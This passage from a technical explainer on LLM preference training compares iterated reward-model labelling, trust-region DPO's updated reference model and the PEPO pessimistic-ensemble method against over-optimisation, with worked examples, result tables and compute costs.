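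The reward model and the gold model disagreed in ways that average scores did not fully capture. The researchers put the two models' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions grew closer as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then moved apart at high KL. New labels thus extend the range in which the reward model is reliable, but the policy can still move outside that range.

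Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. In practice, most of the expense and delay would come from collecting human preferences in every round. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, so the study cannot show whether people would have seen the same improvement.

### Updating the reference model

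*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) proposes trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model that DPO keeps frozen. During training, TR-DPO either replaces the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals or repeatedly blends some of the policy's weights into it.

Algebraically, updating the reference model loosens the constraint on the policy, although the method's name suggests a tighter one. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ fits the raters' preference by making A nine times as probable as B. If the trained policy then becomes the reference model, fitting the same preference again makes A 81 times as probable as B, the same ratio that ordinary DPO would reach with $\beta = 0.25$. In practice, the updates come before training has converged, so the effect is less exact, but a moving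 reference still allows the policy to move further from its starting point.

Each replacement also resets every margin to zero. A pair's influence on the DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is its margin. This is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.5 at zero, so a pair that the policy had already learned to a margin of 3 has about ten times as much influence after the reset. This could help the policy correct earlier side effects of training, or it could lead the policy to memorise the pairs.

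Barla and colleagues class TR-DPO as a heuristic method that sometimes works in practice but has no guarantee against over-optimisation. A fair test has to measure KL divergence from the original model, because divergence from a moving reference may look small throughout the run. It also has to compare TR-DPO with DPO at lower values of $\beta$ as well as the same one, because a lower $\beta$ might give DPO the same benefit.

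TR-DPO needs no extra labels or reward models. However, it cannot use the common shortcut of computing the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset once and storing them, because they change with every update to the reference model.

### Pessimistic ensembles of policies

PEPO, Barla and colleagues' method, applies the idea of a reward-model ensemble to DPO. It splits the preference pairs into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate low-rank adapter on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. At generation time, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to each possible answer, after a correction for scale, and rescales the results to sum to one, so an answer can become likely only if every adapter gives it a relatively high probability.

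Computing this over whole answers is expensive, so most of their experiments apply it token by token. Suppose two members assign these probabilities to the next token:

| Token | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Y | 30% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Z | 10% | 45% | 10% | 15% |

Member 2 gives Z a high probability, perhaps because of a few lucky comparisons in its part of the data, but the combined policy gives Z only 15%.

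On AlpacaEval, PEPO kept higher win rates than DPO throughout training on all four base models, and its best win rates were also higher than those of DPO and two other methods designed against over-optimisation. Comparing the curves epoch by epoch is not fair, because each of PEPO's $L$ members trains on only $1/L$ of the pairs per epoch. With four members, each needs four epochs to get as many updates as DPO gets in one, so slower training could explain part of the delay in PEPO's decline. The higher peaks matter because slower training alone would not be expected to produce them.

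The comparison has other weaknesses. All runs used one seed. Barla and colleagues also tried ensembles of two, three and four members, and if they took the best of these, PEPO had more chances at a high score. They could separate the effect of pessimism from that of slower training by plotting win rate against updates per member and against KL divergence from the starting model.

PEPO does not remove the decline in every case either. In one experiment, they trained the members of a Llama ensemble with ordinary DPO and combined them in two ways:

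| Method of combining members | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 72.7% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Token by token | 67.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% |

The standard errors are about 1.6 points, so the 4.6-point fall after the first epoch in the top row is probably more than noise from the choice of prompts. The 2.4-point fall in the bottom row could easily be chance. Users of PEPO still need to choose a checkpoint.

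The theoretical guarantee applies only to a finite list of prompts and answers, and it depends on how well the data cover good answers, not every possible answer. It also requires the ensemble size $L$ to be at least $\tfrac{7}{2}\log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and answers and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For one prompt with 20 answers and $\delta = 0.05$, that means 21 members. In a simulation of a problem this size, three members worked best and larger ensembles learned more slowly. The language-model ensembles had two to four members, far below the theorem's minimum, so the evidence for them is only experimental.

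Training takes little extra compute because the members share one frozen base model, each adapter adds about 0.5 to 1.5% more parameters, and each epoch processes the same total amount of data as DPO. Generation takes more, since every token needs a pass through each member. Combining whole answers is slower still, because the sampler draws an answer from one member and often rejects it when the others disagree. The acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on, and generating and judging answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts then took about 80 hours on an A100, compared with 1.25 hours when the members were combined token by token.

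That falling acceptance rate may be useful in itself, because it shows that the members increasingly disagree about which answers are good, and a team can measure it without a judge or a gold model. Nobody has yet tested whether the acceptance rate starts to fall before the win rate does.

PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights. A later training stage would have no checkpoint to start from, so Barla and colleagues recommend using PEPO only as the last step.
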